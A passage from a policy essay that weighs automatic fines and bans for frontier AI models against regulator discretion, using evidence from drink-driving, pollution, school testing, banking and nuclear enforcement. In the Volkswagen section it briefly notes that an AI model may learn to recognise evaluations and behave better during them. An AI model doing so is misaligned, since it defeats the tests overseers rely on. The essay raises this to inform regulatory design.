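Officials could also still be lenient. When the small mountain town of Soda Springs faced stricter limits that its plant couldn't meet, the regional board repeatedly extended its deadline, which may have spared it $960,000 or more in fines. The local utility used the time to win its customers' support and finish a $19.5 million upgrade, and it was complying consistently by 2017. Applying the rule strictly would have cost the town money without improving the plant any sooner.

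For AI, setting a large enough fine is easier than collecting it, since a legislature can set a daily fine above the daily profit from a failed model. Collection takes staff, good records and a deadline. In 2010, California's state board adopted a deadline requiring the regional boards to act within 18 months of a violation. That is slow for an AI model, which its developer may replace within a year.

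### Losing a licence before or after conviction

Drink-driving laws give the clearest evidence that speed matters. According to an older fact sheet from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, 41 states and Washington, DC immediately suspend or revoke the licence of a driver who reaches the legal alcohol limit on a breath test or refuses to take one. The driver can then appeal to the licensing authority. This closely resembles the imagined clause with prompt review, and the Supreme Court has accepted similar schemes for drivers who refuse the test.

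Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina (2007), in *Effects of drivers' license suspension policies on alcohol-related crash involvement*, compared laws that suspend a driver's licence before conviction with laws that suspend it only afterwards. They used monthly data on fatal crashes in 46 states from 1976 to 2002, estimated the effect separately in each state while controlling for other drink-driving measures, and then combined the results. Suspension before conviction reduced drivers' involvement in alcohol-related fatal crashes by 5%, which they estimated saved at least 800 lives a year. Suspension after conviction had no discernible effect.

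They conclude that the speed of a penalty seems to matter more than its severity. But the early suspensions were also more certain. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* describes how courts often failed to impose the full suspension that the law provided, and how campaigners then pressed for laws that let the licensing authority act at the time of arrest. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a faster penalty from the effect of one that judges could no longer shorten. This hardly matters for someone designing an automatic sanction, which would make penalties both faster and more certain.

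The early suspensions worked about equally well on drivers who had drunk less than the legal limit, which is awkward because those drivers weren't at risk of failing the test. Perhaps people became more careful in general, as a developer might leave a margin below 20 compliant answers. Attitudes to drink-driving may also have been changing in the states that passed these laws, with some of the effect wrongly attributed to the laws.

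In a later review, NHTSA warns that much of the research is dated. It cites a summary of 12 evaluations up to 1991, which found an average reduction in crashes of 13%, so the long-run study's 5% is comparatively small. It also cites 2017 research in which states with immediate suspension had fewer drinking drivers in fatal crashes, especially if the suspension lasted 91 days or more. The length of a suspension may therefore matter as well as its speed, which qualifies the 2007 conclusion.

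### Water meters in Fresno

Fresno, California, restricted lawn watering to certain nights and relied on a few part-time inspectors to catch violations. *Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment that almost entirely automated this detection. In the summer of 2018, the researchers worked with the city to assign some households to automatic enforcement, in which a smart meter reported heavy water use during prohibited hours. The analysis covered 88,904 households over three months.

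The city couldn't tell from the meters whether water was going to a sprinkler or a shower, so it presumed that a household was watering its lawn if it used more than 300, 500 or 700 gallons in an hour, depending on its group. Households received a warning for the first month with a violation and, in the standard version, fines of up to $100 for later ones.

Automatic enforcement raised the share of households fined from 0.1% to 14.3%, and reduced violations by 17% and water use by about 3%. Cutting the fines to a half or a quarter of the standard amount made little difference. This fits the idea that the certainty of a fine matters more than its size, although the experiment was short and the fines arrived on the following month's bill.

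The trial was unpopular. Complaints and disputes rose by 1,102%, and the city had to stop issuing penalties for 12 days in August to catch up with the calls. Wealthier households and heavy water users complained the most. The city suspended fines the day after the trial ended. In April 2019 the council voted unanimously to ban fines based on meter readings. It also raised the limit to 400 gallons an hour and halved the maximum fine.

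This experiment tested better detection more than the removal of discretion, since the inspectors had missed most violations rather than chosen to forgive them. Its political lesson is more relevant to AI. The rule did what the city wanted but lasted only one summer. An AI developer with a blocked $100 million release would have more money and better lobbyists than Fresno's homeowners. A legislature would also find it easier to repeal a rule that had just stopped a popular product than one that had quietly prevented a harm.

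### Flat penalties and rising ones

The hypothetical clause sets the same daily fine for a first breach as for a fifth. Studies of pollution penalties suggest that this is a mistake, no matter who imposes the fine.

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency classifies plants with repeated or especially serious violations as "high priority". Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) describe a Texas oil refinery that received this classification after a leak in 2011. When the refinery had another small release the next year, its fine was double what it would otherwise have been, and the extra scrutiny lasted until the refinery had invested in better equipment. Across 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013, average fines per quarter were about $40 for plants in compliance, $610 for ordinary violators and $8,050 for high-priority violators.

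Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimate what would happen if fines no longer rose for plants that don't fix their problems. If the agency collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would be 164% higher. To keep damage constant, it would have to collect 519% more in fines. A rising scale lets plants fix minor problems while fines are low, and keeps the threat of heavy fines for those that don't.

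Kang and Silveira found something similar in water regulation. If regulators had to charge the same amount for each violation, regardless of how many a plant committed, they would have to impose 10% more in penalties to achieve the same compliance.

These predictions come from models that compare flat penalties with rising ones, not fixed penalties with discretionary ones. Some criteria for the high-priority category are as mechanical as a test score, such as operating without a required permit, while others need judgment, such as a "substantial" failure to keep records. A legislature could write the whole scale into law without leaving any decision to officials, for example by doubling the daily fine each time a developer releases another failed model within three years.

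Penalties that rise with repeated failures, like the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, work best when early failures do little damage. Repairs also didn't always work, and a high-priority plant that invested in pollution control had a 49% chance of returning to full compliance in the following quarter. A regulator can tolerate a failed repair when the problem is a leaking valve, but perhaps not when it is a dangerous AI model.

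### Passing the test without meeting the standard

American schools provide the largest trial of fixed consequences for failed tests. The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year and to set rising targets, with every pupil due to reach proficiency by 2014. A school that received federal money for poor pupils and missed its targets two years in a row had to let pupils transfer elsewhere. Further failures brought free tutoring, then "corrective action" and finally restructuring, which could mean replacing the staff or handing the school to new management. Schools moved to the next step automatically when they failed, although local officials had some choice about what form the later steps took.

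Ahn and Vigdor (2014), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind's Accountability Sanctions on School Performance*, compared schools in North Carolina that barely missed their targets with schools that barely met them. Such schools are otherwise much alike, so a later difference in results is probably due to the sanctions. The biggest gains came from restructuring, which changed a school's leadership and management. Schools also showed some signs of improvement when they first became subject to sanctions, but the sanctions between that point and restructuring had no significant effect. Schools didn't appear to help weaker pupils at the expense of stronger ones.

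The method provides little evidence about schools far from the target, and it measures success mostly with the kind of test that triggered the sanctions. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2011) instead used a national test that had no consequences for schools. They found gains in mathematics among nine- and ten-year-olds but none in reading. The sanctions therefore probably did some good, though less than the law's supporters had hoped.

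Earlier evidence from Chicago showed that teachers could also respond to sanctions by cheating. In 1996 the city began to put schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading, and to hold back pupils who scored too low. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers who had changed their pupils' answers. They searched the city's results from 1993 to 2000 for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose pupils gave the same unlikely strings of answers. They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that it became more common where the new rules gave teachers more to lose. When the district later retested some of the classes under supervision, scores fell sharply in the suspect classes but not in the others.

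Schools probably distorted the results more through legal responses than through cheating. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), Jacob found that Chicago's scores rose sharply on the high-stakes test, but that younger pupils did no better on a low-stakes state test. Schools also placed more pupils in special education and spent less time on science and social studies. An AI developer could likewise neglect dangers that a safety evaluation doesn't cover, or argue that a new product falls outside the definition of a frontier model.

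The law let states decide what counted as proficient, so they could reduce failures by lowering the standard. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, 15 states lowered at least one of their standards between 2005 and 2007. An agency facing complaints about an AI ban could similarly raise the threshold from 20 answers to 30.

By 2011, as the federal law's deadline approached, nearly half of public schools were missing their targets, and Congress hadn't agreed on a replacement for the law. The Education Department began offering states waivers from the main sanctions if they adopted other reforms, including teacher evaluations that took account of pupils' progress. More than 40 states accepted. Washington State lost its waiver in 2014 because it wouldn't make the required change to its teacher evaluations, and nearly all its schools then counted as failing again. Congress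 replaced the law in 2015 and gave states much more say over what to do with failing schools.

The waivers were a sensible response to a target that almost nobody could meet. They also gave one federal official more power over school policy than the original law did, because every state needed a waiver and only that official could grant one. A drafter who adds a waiver to the imagined clause should limit the conditions officials may attach to it.

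#### Who holds the answer sheet

Chicago's teachers were well placed to cheat because they gave the tests used to judge them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, studied a similar conflict of interest in Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own environmental auditors. That arrangement encouraged corruption and false reports. In a two-year experiment, some plants were instead randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. The reports became more accurate, and the plants polluted less.

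This matters for the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, under which developers could pay the people who assess their models. Anthropic's ban on payments that depend on the results is useful, but a developer could still choose a more lenient evaluator next time. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund would prevent that, and would cost little in an industry this small.

Self-reporting can work under some conditions. In California, 95% of recorded water violations came from the plants' own reports, even though each serious violation could cost a plant $3,000. Kang and Silveira point out that employees who falsify a report risk prosecution, while those who truthfully report a violation aren't personally liable for it. The boards also inspected most plants at least once a year. Nobody knows how many violations went unreported, and Treves and colleagues mention a drinks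 manufacturer that falsified its reports for years. Still, an AI law could similarly make it much riskier for an employee to hide a bad result than to report one.

### How far the results carry over to frontier AI

It is tempting to conclude that fast, certain penalties work when a test measures the harm itself. Drink-driving fits that idea fairly well, but the sewage plants contradict it. Their tests measured the pollutants directly, and more certain fines still had no clear effect. Fresno contradicts it from the other side, since a crude limit on gallons per hour changed behaviour quite well. What people could do most cheaply to avoid the penalty seems to explain more:

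| Rule | How well the test tracks the problem | Cheapest way to avoid the penalty | Result of firmer enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breath-alcohol limit | Well | Not driving after drinking | Fewer fatal crashes |
| Deadline for pollution reports | Exactly | Filing on time | Far fewer late reports at private sites |
| Limits on sewage pollution | Well | Often a costly upgrade | No clear change |
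| Limits on lawn watering | Roughly | Resetting a sprinkler timer | 17% fewer violations |
| Chicago school tests | Partly | Teaching to the test, or cheating | Scores rose more than learning |

The hypothetical clause could rank near the top or the bottom of this table. Training a model to refuse harmful requests costs little compared with the income from a release, so a guaranteed penalty should have a strong effect. But training it to refuse only requests that resemble the test may cost even less. The clause's effectiveness would therefore depend as much on new test questions and independent testers as on the automatic penalty.

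Officials' extra information supports the case for discretion only if they use it to pursue the law's aim. Gujarat's inspectors used their knowledge to find the worst polluters. American judges also knew more about each driver than a breath test could show, but the license suspensions that depended on them had no visible effect on fatal crashes. An AI agency would probably know the few developers it regulates very well, which would make its judgment better informed but also increase the risk of capture.

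*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* found that a fine for water pollution cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, because other plants reacted almost as strongly as the one fined. The few leading AI developers watch each other closely, so one well-publicised ban might influence all of them. An official with discretion could also achieve this by acting firmly in the first case. But if that case went wrong, it would be just as visible, and with so few developers there might not be another case for a year or more.

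Wrongful sanctions also do more damage when a rule covers a few AI models rather than many households. A city that wrongly fines 1% of 100,000 households can refund 1,000 small fines, but wrongly banning one of five leading AI models takes a fifth of the best products off the market.

Nobody could measure the effect of an AI sanction this way. The researchers needed crash data from 46 states over 27 years to detect a 5% reduction. If frontier models caused ten serious incidents a year, a 5% reduction would be half an incident, while the yearly total would typically vary by about three by chance alone. A legislature would have to judge the sanction by other evidence, such as whether independent testers found stronger safeguards when they used questions that developers had never seen.

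## The record of automatic fines for emissions

Several laws on air pollution and fuel use charge companies a set amount for each unit by which they miss a limit. Some have applied for decades, so they are the best long-run evidence on the daily fine in the imagined clause. The charges have worked very well for power stations and much less well for cars.

### Sulphur dioxide from American power stations

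Under the US Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, power stations receive or buy allowances that each permit them to emit one ton of sulphur dioxide. They have 60 days after each year ends to buy any allowances they lack. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then freezes their accounts and compares their allowances with their emissions.

A power station without enough allowances owes $2,000 for each excess ton of emissions, adjusted for inflation since 1990. For 2026, the penalty is $5,200 a ton, according to EPA (2025). The U.S. Code makes the penalty "due and payable without demand". The operator must also make up the excess, normally by giving up the same number of allowances the following year, so paying the penalty doesn't buy the right to pollute.

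The fines depend on measurements from monitors that run continuously in the chimneys. Testers compare each monitor with a reference method, and in 2000 the average difference for sulphur dioxide was 3.65%. In a separate test, they check whether the monitor consistently reads too low. If it does, the operator has to scale up all its readings. Operators also can't gain by switching a monitor off, because the plant legally counts as having run without pollution controls for any missing period they can't otherwise account for.

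According to EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (2001), six of 2,262 generating units were short of allowances in 2000, by 54 tons in total, and their operators owed automatic penalties of $144,828. Buying the missing allowances would have cost at most about $8,400, so the operators had almost certainly fallen short by mistake. In 2005 the price of an allowance rose from about $700 to $1,550, roughly half the penalty of $3,042 per ton. EPA's *Acid Rain Program 2005 Progress Report* (2006) shows that all 3,456 units still complied that year.

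Compliance was also 100% in 2021 and 2022, according to EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023) and EPA's *Progress Report* (2023). But complying now costs almost nothing, so this is weak evidence that the penalty still deters anyone. EPA's *Progress Report* (2021) gives emissions of 778,120 tons for 2020 and about 66 million available allowances, enough for about 85 years at that rate. The only bidder in EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2025) paid one cent per allowance, and nobody bid in EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026).

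Reilly (2026) reported in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* that sulphur dioxide emissions from coal-fired plants rose by more than 18% in 2025. That increase was very unlikely to trigger penalties under this programme because there were so many spare allowances. An automatic penalty enforces the limit set in law, even if that limit no longer restrains emissions.

Officials kept some discretion through two narrow exceptions. The penalty doesn't apply to emissions that the government authorised during an energy emergency. EPA's *Excess Emissions* (1993) also lets the agency postpone taking the replacement allowances if taking them immediately would threaten the electricity supply. If a company refused to pay, the government would still have to pursue the debt, and the recent American rulings on juries might then apply.

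### Carbon dioxide in Europe

The EU's Emissions Trading System has a similar charge for carbon dioxide, which the Court of Justice upheld in *Billerud* when it was €40 a tonne. The charge is now €100 a tonne, rising with inflation, and the operator must still surrender the missing allowances. Allowances sold for about €65 on average in 2024, so an operator that missed the deadline paid at least two and a half times the cost of complying. Authorities also publish the names of the operators they penalise, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*.

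In 2024, operators responsible for over 99% of emissions from power, industry and aviation complied on time, according to the European Commission's *The functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025). Authorities imposed the automatic fine on 31 installations and 11 aircraft operators, or about 0.4% of the 8,704 installations and 3% of the 393 aircraft operators listed in the Commission's *Technical information* (2025). The 36 penalties for breaches of installations' emissions duties totalled €476.5 million.

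Calculating the charge takes one multiplication, but national authorities make many decisions before that. They approve each operator's plan for monitoring its emissions and check the annual reports, which private verifiers have already examined. If a report is late or a verifier won't approve it, the authority makes its own, deliberately high estimate of the emissions. Authorities in 12 countries did this for 62 installations in 2024.

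The checks also vary widely. Finland and Poland analysed every installation's report in detail, while Sweden analysed 5% and Belgium 10%. Eighteen countries inspected installations on site. Two plants that make the same mistake therefore owe the same charge only if someone notices both. An AI law that fixed the fine but left testing to national agencies would have the same problem.

### Cars, where lawmakers stepped in

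The EU also sets each carmaker a target for the average carbon dioxide emissions of its new cars. A maker that exceeds it owes €95 for each gram per kilometre of excess, multiplied by the number of new vehicles registered, according to a Commission proposal published by the Council of the EU. For a maker that misses its target by 2 grams per kilometre and registers a million cars, the sum is:

> 2 × €95 × 1,000,000 = €190 million

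From 2025, average emissions from new cars across the EU had to be 15% below their 2021 level. Carmakers could meet their targets by selling more electric cars or by forming a pool with a competitor whose emissions were below its target, usually by paying that competitor. Many were still likely to miss their targets, and the fines could have reached billions of euros.

In May 2025, before any fines for that year fell due, the EU approved an amendment that lets makers average their results over 2025, 2026 and 2027. Officials assess compliance only at the end of the three years, according to the amendment's recitals, which EU Monitor reproduces. The amendment took effect on 9 July 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Additional flexibility as regards the calculation of manufacturers' compliance*. If the maker in the example is 2 grams over in 2025, on target in 2026 and 2 grams under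 in 2027, with equal sales each year, its bill falls from €190 million to nothing. Makers can also wait until the end of 2027 to form a pool for 2025.

The charge is still automatic on paper. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2025), the Commission "shall impose" it on any maker whose three-year average emissions are too high. Lawmakers kept this duty but changed the emissions figure that triggers it.

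In a statement reproduced by Europalov, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the change would "grant more flexibility to this key sector" without abandoning the EU's climate goals. Carmakers must still make up for a bad first year. But the ICCT, a clean transport research organisation, concludes that averaging in effect delays the 2025 target, leading carmakers to sell more combustion cars and fewer electric ones and substantially increasing emissions. CarExpert's *Europe relaxes CO2 emissions rules in win for carmakers* put the possible saving in fines at billions of euros.

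The United States went further in the same summer. Its fuel-economy law had fined carmakers up to $17 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which their average fell short of the standard. At that rate, missing the standard by one mile per gallon across a million cars would have cost $170 million. Stellantis, which makes Jeeps, had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for earlier years.

In July 2025 Congress reduced the rate to zero in a budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The standards remained in force, but missing them no longer cost anything. The change also covered past model years for which the government hadn't yet sent a penalty notice, in practice 2022 onwards. Because the government had been slow to send these notices, the industry had several years to get the debt cancelled.

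### Volkswagen and the recognisable test

Carmakers have also avoided penalties by cheating on emissions tests. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that recognised official tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the pattern of speeds. The software turned the pollution controls fully on for the test and weakened them on the road, where some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen would have owed nothing under an automatic fine based on the laboratory result.

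Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after American officials made clear they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

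This case supports discretion more strongly than anything in the record of the emissions charges. The cars had passed, so a rule based only on the test result would have let the new models go on sale. Officials got the admission because they could withhold approval on suspicion. Regulators would lose that power if a legislature made a pass binding on them.

The problem is harder with AI models, because a model can learn to recognise tests and behave better during them without its developer intending it, and the developer may not know. In Volkswagen's case, investigators could find the software and the engineers who wrote it.

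### Why the power station charges worked, and where AI differs

A ton of sulphur dioxide from one chimney is much the same as a ton from another, so the law can charge by the ton. Harmful answers vary more in severity. One that explains how to make a pathogen spread more easily may matter more than 30 that explain how to pick a lock, yet the imagined clause would ban only the model that gave the 30. Drafters could weight the requests by severity, but someone would have to decide how many lock-picking answers equal one about a pathogen.

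Power companies and regulators also agree on how to measure a ton. Evaluators don't yet agree on tests for the most serious AI risks, but an AI law could already copy the Acid Rain Program's rule on low readings. If checks showed that an automated grader missed some compliant answers, testers could raise every count to correct for this.

Chimney monitors also have the advantage of recording what a plant actually emits all year. The nearest AI equivalent would be to sample real conversations and count how often the model complied with harmful requests. There would be no test for the model to recognise, but sampling would raise privacy concerns and produce a result only after release. It wouldn't work for a model that people run on their own computers.

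#### A fine for each answer

Emissions charges grow with the size of the excess, so a small measurement error changes the bill only slightly. Under the imagined clause, a single misread answer can decide whether the developer faces both a ban and the full daily fine, or no penalty. A legislature could instead charge $50,000 a day for each compliant answer from the 20th onwards.

If a model with a true rate of 8% failed by chance, it would exceed 19 compliant answers by about 2.8 on average, and its developer would owe about $140,000 a day. A model with a true rate of 20% would give about 40 compliant answers, and its developer would owe about $1.05 million a day.

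This is much fairer to a developer that fails by bad luck, but it would be just as lenient to the developer of a dangerous model that happened to score 22. The developer in the earlier example earns about $274,000 a day, so it could release that model, pay $150,000 a day and still make money. Letting companies pay to break a rule is acceptable for sulphur dioxide, where the aim is to limit total emissions, but not for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

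#### A lawful way out

A power station that is about to exceed its allowances can buy more, usually from a company that has cut its own emissions by more than it had to. Trading in the EU's carbon market reached €777 billion in 2025, according to ESMA's *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026), so an operator can almost always find a seller. This makes a strict penalty much easier to defend, because a company that pays it could have bought allowances for less.

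AI developers couldn't sensibly trade in the same way. Suppose one model gives 5 compliant answers and another gives 33. The average is 19, which would pass, but an attacker would use the worse model. Averaging over three years fails for a similar reason, because a safer model in 2028 doesn't undo an attack that an earlier one made possible in 2026.

A developer whose model fails an evaluation can repair it and have it tested again. A fixed period for repair before release would let the developer avoid the fine, just as power stations get 60 days to buy allowances. This would work well for weak safeguards, which developers can often improve in weeks. But a developer that didn't know how to remove a dangerous tendency could not lawfully release the model.

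#### Thousands of routine cases

Because emissions authorities oversee thousands of installations, they handle the same few problems every year. A frontier AI law might cover five or ten companies, so its first sanction could also be the first real test of the protocol.

### What the legislature can still do

The four schemes suggest that automatic charges last longer when few companies owe them:

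| Scheme | Who faced the charge | What happened to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acid Rain Program | Operators of six units in 2000, nobody in 2005 | Still in force, rising with inflation |
| EU Emissions Trading System | 42 operators for 2024 | Still in force, rising with inflation |
| EU car emissions | Large carmakers, with billions of euros at stake | Compliance averaged over three years |
| US fuel economy | Large carmakers, some paying repeatedly | Cut to zero |

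Four cases can't prove the point, and it is uncertain which causes which. A charge may last because few companies owe it, or companies may comply because they expect it to last. Lawmakers can also loosen the emissions limit without changing the charge. Dwyer (2026) reported in *Q&A* that the European Commission proposed in July 2026 to cut emissions under the carbon market more slowly from 2031.

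Leniency from a legislature has some advantages over leniency from a regulator, because it happens in public and normally applies to every company, whereas an official can quietly let one off. It may also be justified if lawmakers set the limit years earlier based on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. But when the EU helped the carmakers that were behind, it also reduced the reward for those that had prepared in time, because competitors had less need to pay them to form a pool.

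Frontier AI developers resemble carmakers far more than power stations in this respect, because they are few, rich and important to their governments' economic plans. If an automatic sanction stopped a leading model, legislators would be tempted, as Kydland and Prescott described, to drop a threat once carrying it out became harmful.

A drafter can reduce that pressure somewhat by requiring tests before release, phasing in the fines and making the agency send each invoice within weeks. But even if the regulator has no discretion, a later legislative majority can still set the fine to zero.

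## The record of automatic suspensions and bans

For decades, four regimes have stopped activities after failed tests: American rules for weak banks, operating limits for nuclear reactors, the ban on food additives that cause cancer, and the suspension of athletes who test positive for drugs. They are the nearest precedents for the release ban in the imagined clause, but they differ widely in who must act before the activity stops.

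### Banks that run short of capital

A bank's capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures them. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital requirements. Regulators could choose among many responses and preferred to work informally with the banks. In about half the cases, this neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the underlying problem. GAO thought regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases, and recommended a "tripwire system" that would force them to respond to specific unsafe practices.

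Congress passed such a system in December 1991, called prompt corrective action, but tied it mainly to capital rather than to unsafe practices. The U.S. Code sorts banks into five categories. The simplest of the measures is the leverage ratio, which is capital as a share of total assets:

| Category | Leverage ratio | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
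| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | No dividends; limits on growth, takeovers and new branches; a plan to rebuild capital, generally within 45 days |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must also take at least one listed measure, such as making the bank sell shares or dismiss directors |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a stricter definition of capital | The regulator must put the bank into receivership within 90 days, or document why another course is better |

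Some of these steps are automatic sanctions in the strict sense. An undercapitalised bank is barred from paying dividends, and no official has to order it to stop. The 90-day rule instead puts a duty on the regulator, who can avoid closing the bank only if the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agrees. A decision to keep the bank open lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes a new one.

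If the bank is still critically undercapitalised, on average, in the quarter that starts 270 days after it first fell that low, the regulator must appoint a receiver to wind it up. The bank can avoid this only if it meets several conditions, including a positive net worth and a falling share of bad loans, and the heads of both agencies certify that they don't expect it to fail.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined how this worked during the financial crisis. From January 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories. Of these, 270 failed, and each failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 223 were still undercapitalised or on the official list of problem banks at the end of the period. Only 30 had clearly recovered, and the other 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the fund.

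A further 25 banks failed without triggering the rule. The median loss was 29.1% of assets at those banks and 27.7% at the banks that triggered it. After adjusting for the banks' condition before they failed, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action had reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The main problem was that capital falls late, because a loan usually goes bad some time before the bank records a loss on it. In early 2008, bad loans were already 4.5% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.25% at healthy ones. Nearly half of the banks that failed after triggering the rule had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by the central bank's Office of Inspector General, also found that regulators had applied the rule properly but that its reliance on capital limited its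 effectiveness.

Regulators could have acted earlier but often didn't. Of 252 banks that failed from 2008 onwards, more than four in five had been on a watch list within the two years before failure, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. In many cases regulators took no enforcement action during that time, or took it only in the last days before the bank triggered the rule or failed.

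These figures probably make the rule look worse than it was. They don't measure how many banks raised extra capital to stay out of the lower categories, which FDIC officials said was common. Regulators also told GAO that the 90-day limit helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait, and gave buyers time to inspect a bank before bidding for it. So the rule was useful for closing banks that couldn't be saved in an orderly way, but it did much less to prevent failures.

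### A bank that passed until the end

Silicon Valley Bank never triggered the rule. It had taken in large deposits from technology companies and invested much of the money in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. According to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the end of that year the bonds it intended to hold to maturity were worth $15.2 billion less than their value in its accounts, a loss nearly equal to its total capital of $15.5 billion.

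The bank didn't have to subtract those losses from its capital. Its holding company therefore reported a capital ratio of 12%, against a Federal Reserve minimum of 4.5%, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). A primer from the Virginia Bankers Association describes the bank as "well capitalized, even at the end", but Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that it was probably insolvent at market prices by early March 2023. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9. On March 10 they asked for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank.

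More accurate measurement wouldn't have prevented this missed trigger, because the accounts were correct under the rules, which left out the danger. The 200 requests in the imagined clause could also leave out a danger.

Discretion failed too. Federal Reserve examiners had 17 open concerns about the bank at the end of 2019, including three about risk management and its ability to pay depositors. In September 2021, they began a review that led to a lower overall rating, but they didn't issue that rating until August 2022, and they still gave the bank's capital the second-best mark. They started an informal enforcement action in July 2022 but hadn't finished it when the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describes its supervision as "too deliberative", with too much time spent gathering more evidence.

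A similar lapse occurred at Signature Bank, which failed two days later. The FDIC first raised concerns about its cash reserves in 2018 but took formal action only the day before it failed. First Republic Bank failed that May, at a cost that the FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of First Republic Bank* estimates at $15.6 billion. Banking Exchange's *FDIC "Missed Opportunities" in First Republic Bank Supervision* reports that the bank had been well capitalised at every examination.

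GAO wants Congress to add triggers based on other warning signs, such as poor management or too much exposure to interest rates. Its 2011 study suggests that this could work. Using several indicators, a model estimated that banks that later failed without triggering the rule had a 20% chance of failing within a year, compared with 3% for healthy banks. FDIC officials replied that the signs that mattered in past crises might not matter in the next one. The FDIC already has discretionary power to act on problems other than capital, and officials told GAO they had used it to escalate a concern only three times since January 2018.

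Congress had not acted on the recommendation as of February 2026, according to GAO, and the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures that August.

### Reactors that break an operating limit

The operating limits in an American nuclear reactor's licence list the equipment that has to be working, how long the operator has to repair it, and what happens if the time runs out. Under typical limits, the operator of a plant with one broken emergency diesel generator has 72 hours to fix it. If the operator can't, they have to stop the nuclear reaction within six hours and cool the reactor down within 36.

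This comes closer than anything in banking to a fully automatic sanction. The operator finds the fault, starts the clock and shuts the plant down without waiting for an order. The trigger also comes early, at the loss of a backup generator rather than after an accident. The second generator still works, and the plant may not need either one.

Shutting down a plant can itself add risk, however, because it changes the plant's temperature and pressure and could create a need for the broken equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document *More About Notices of Enforcement Discretion* explains that NRC staff may therefore choose not to enforce a limit when complying would put the plant through such a change unnecessarily. They may do the same when a required test or inspection would be inappropriate in the plant's current condition.

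According to the NRC, an operator requesting this relief must describe the measures that will compensate for the fault, explain how long the plant needs, and show why the public would face no potential harm. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* restricts relief to temporary breaches that the operator didn't anticipate, and a later version calls for an objective staff assessment of the risk of continuing to operate. In 1994 the NRC found that its staff were applying the policy inconsistently despite the written criteria, and it set up a team to review the policy.

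The NRC publishes each case. Its *NOEDs Issued to Power Reactor Licensees* lists 17 notices for 2000 and 20 for 2003, but only 22 for the ten years from 2015 to 2024. With roughly 95 reactors running, that is about one notice per 40 years of reactor operation. Five of the 22 came in 2024, so the number isn't falling steadily. Some of the long-term decline may be due to licence changes that allow longer repairs when risk calculations support them, which would mean the rule itself has become more lenient.

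The list shows only two refusals, one in 2012 and one in 2013. Operators probably don't ask when they expect a refusal, though the low number could also mean that the agency approves almost anything. Publishing the list at least lets outsiders see which plants keep asking. Wolf Creek in Kansas, for example, appears in seven different years.

The practice remains in use. The NRC was renewing the paperwork for relief requests in May 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Paperwork for Nuclear Plant Mercy Rules* (2026). No American power reactor has had a core meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, although it is impossible to tell how much of that is due to operating limits rather than better equipment and training.

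### Food additives that cause cancer

The Delaney Clause, which became law in 1958, forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose or the additive's benefits. Congress passed a similar ban for colourings in 1960. The FDA still decides whether the evidence shows that a substance causes cancer, but if it finds that the substance does, it must refuse approval.

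There was a sensible case for such a strict rule. Scientists couldn't identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, and a flat ban gave companies a clear reason to drop a suspect chemical before spending money on it. Nobody can count the additives that never reached the market for that reason. But the rule also fixed the science of 1958 in law. As scientists learned to detect smaller amounts, and found that some chemicals cause cancer in rats by a route that doesn't exist in people, the rule began to ban substances with almost no risk.

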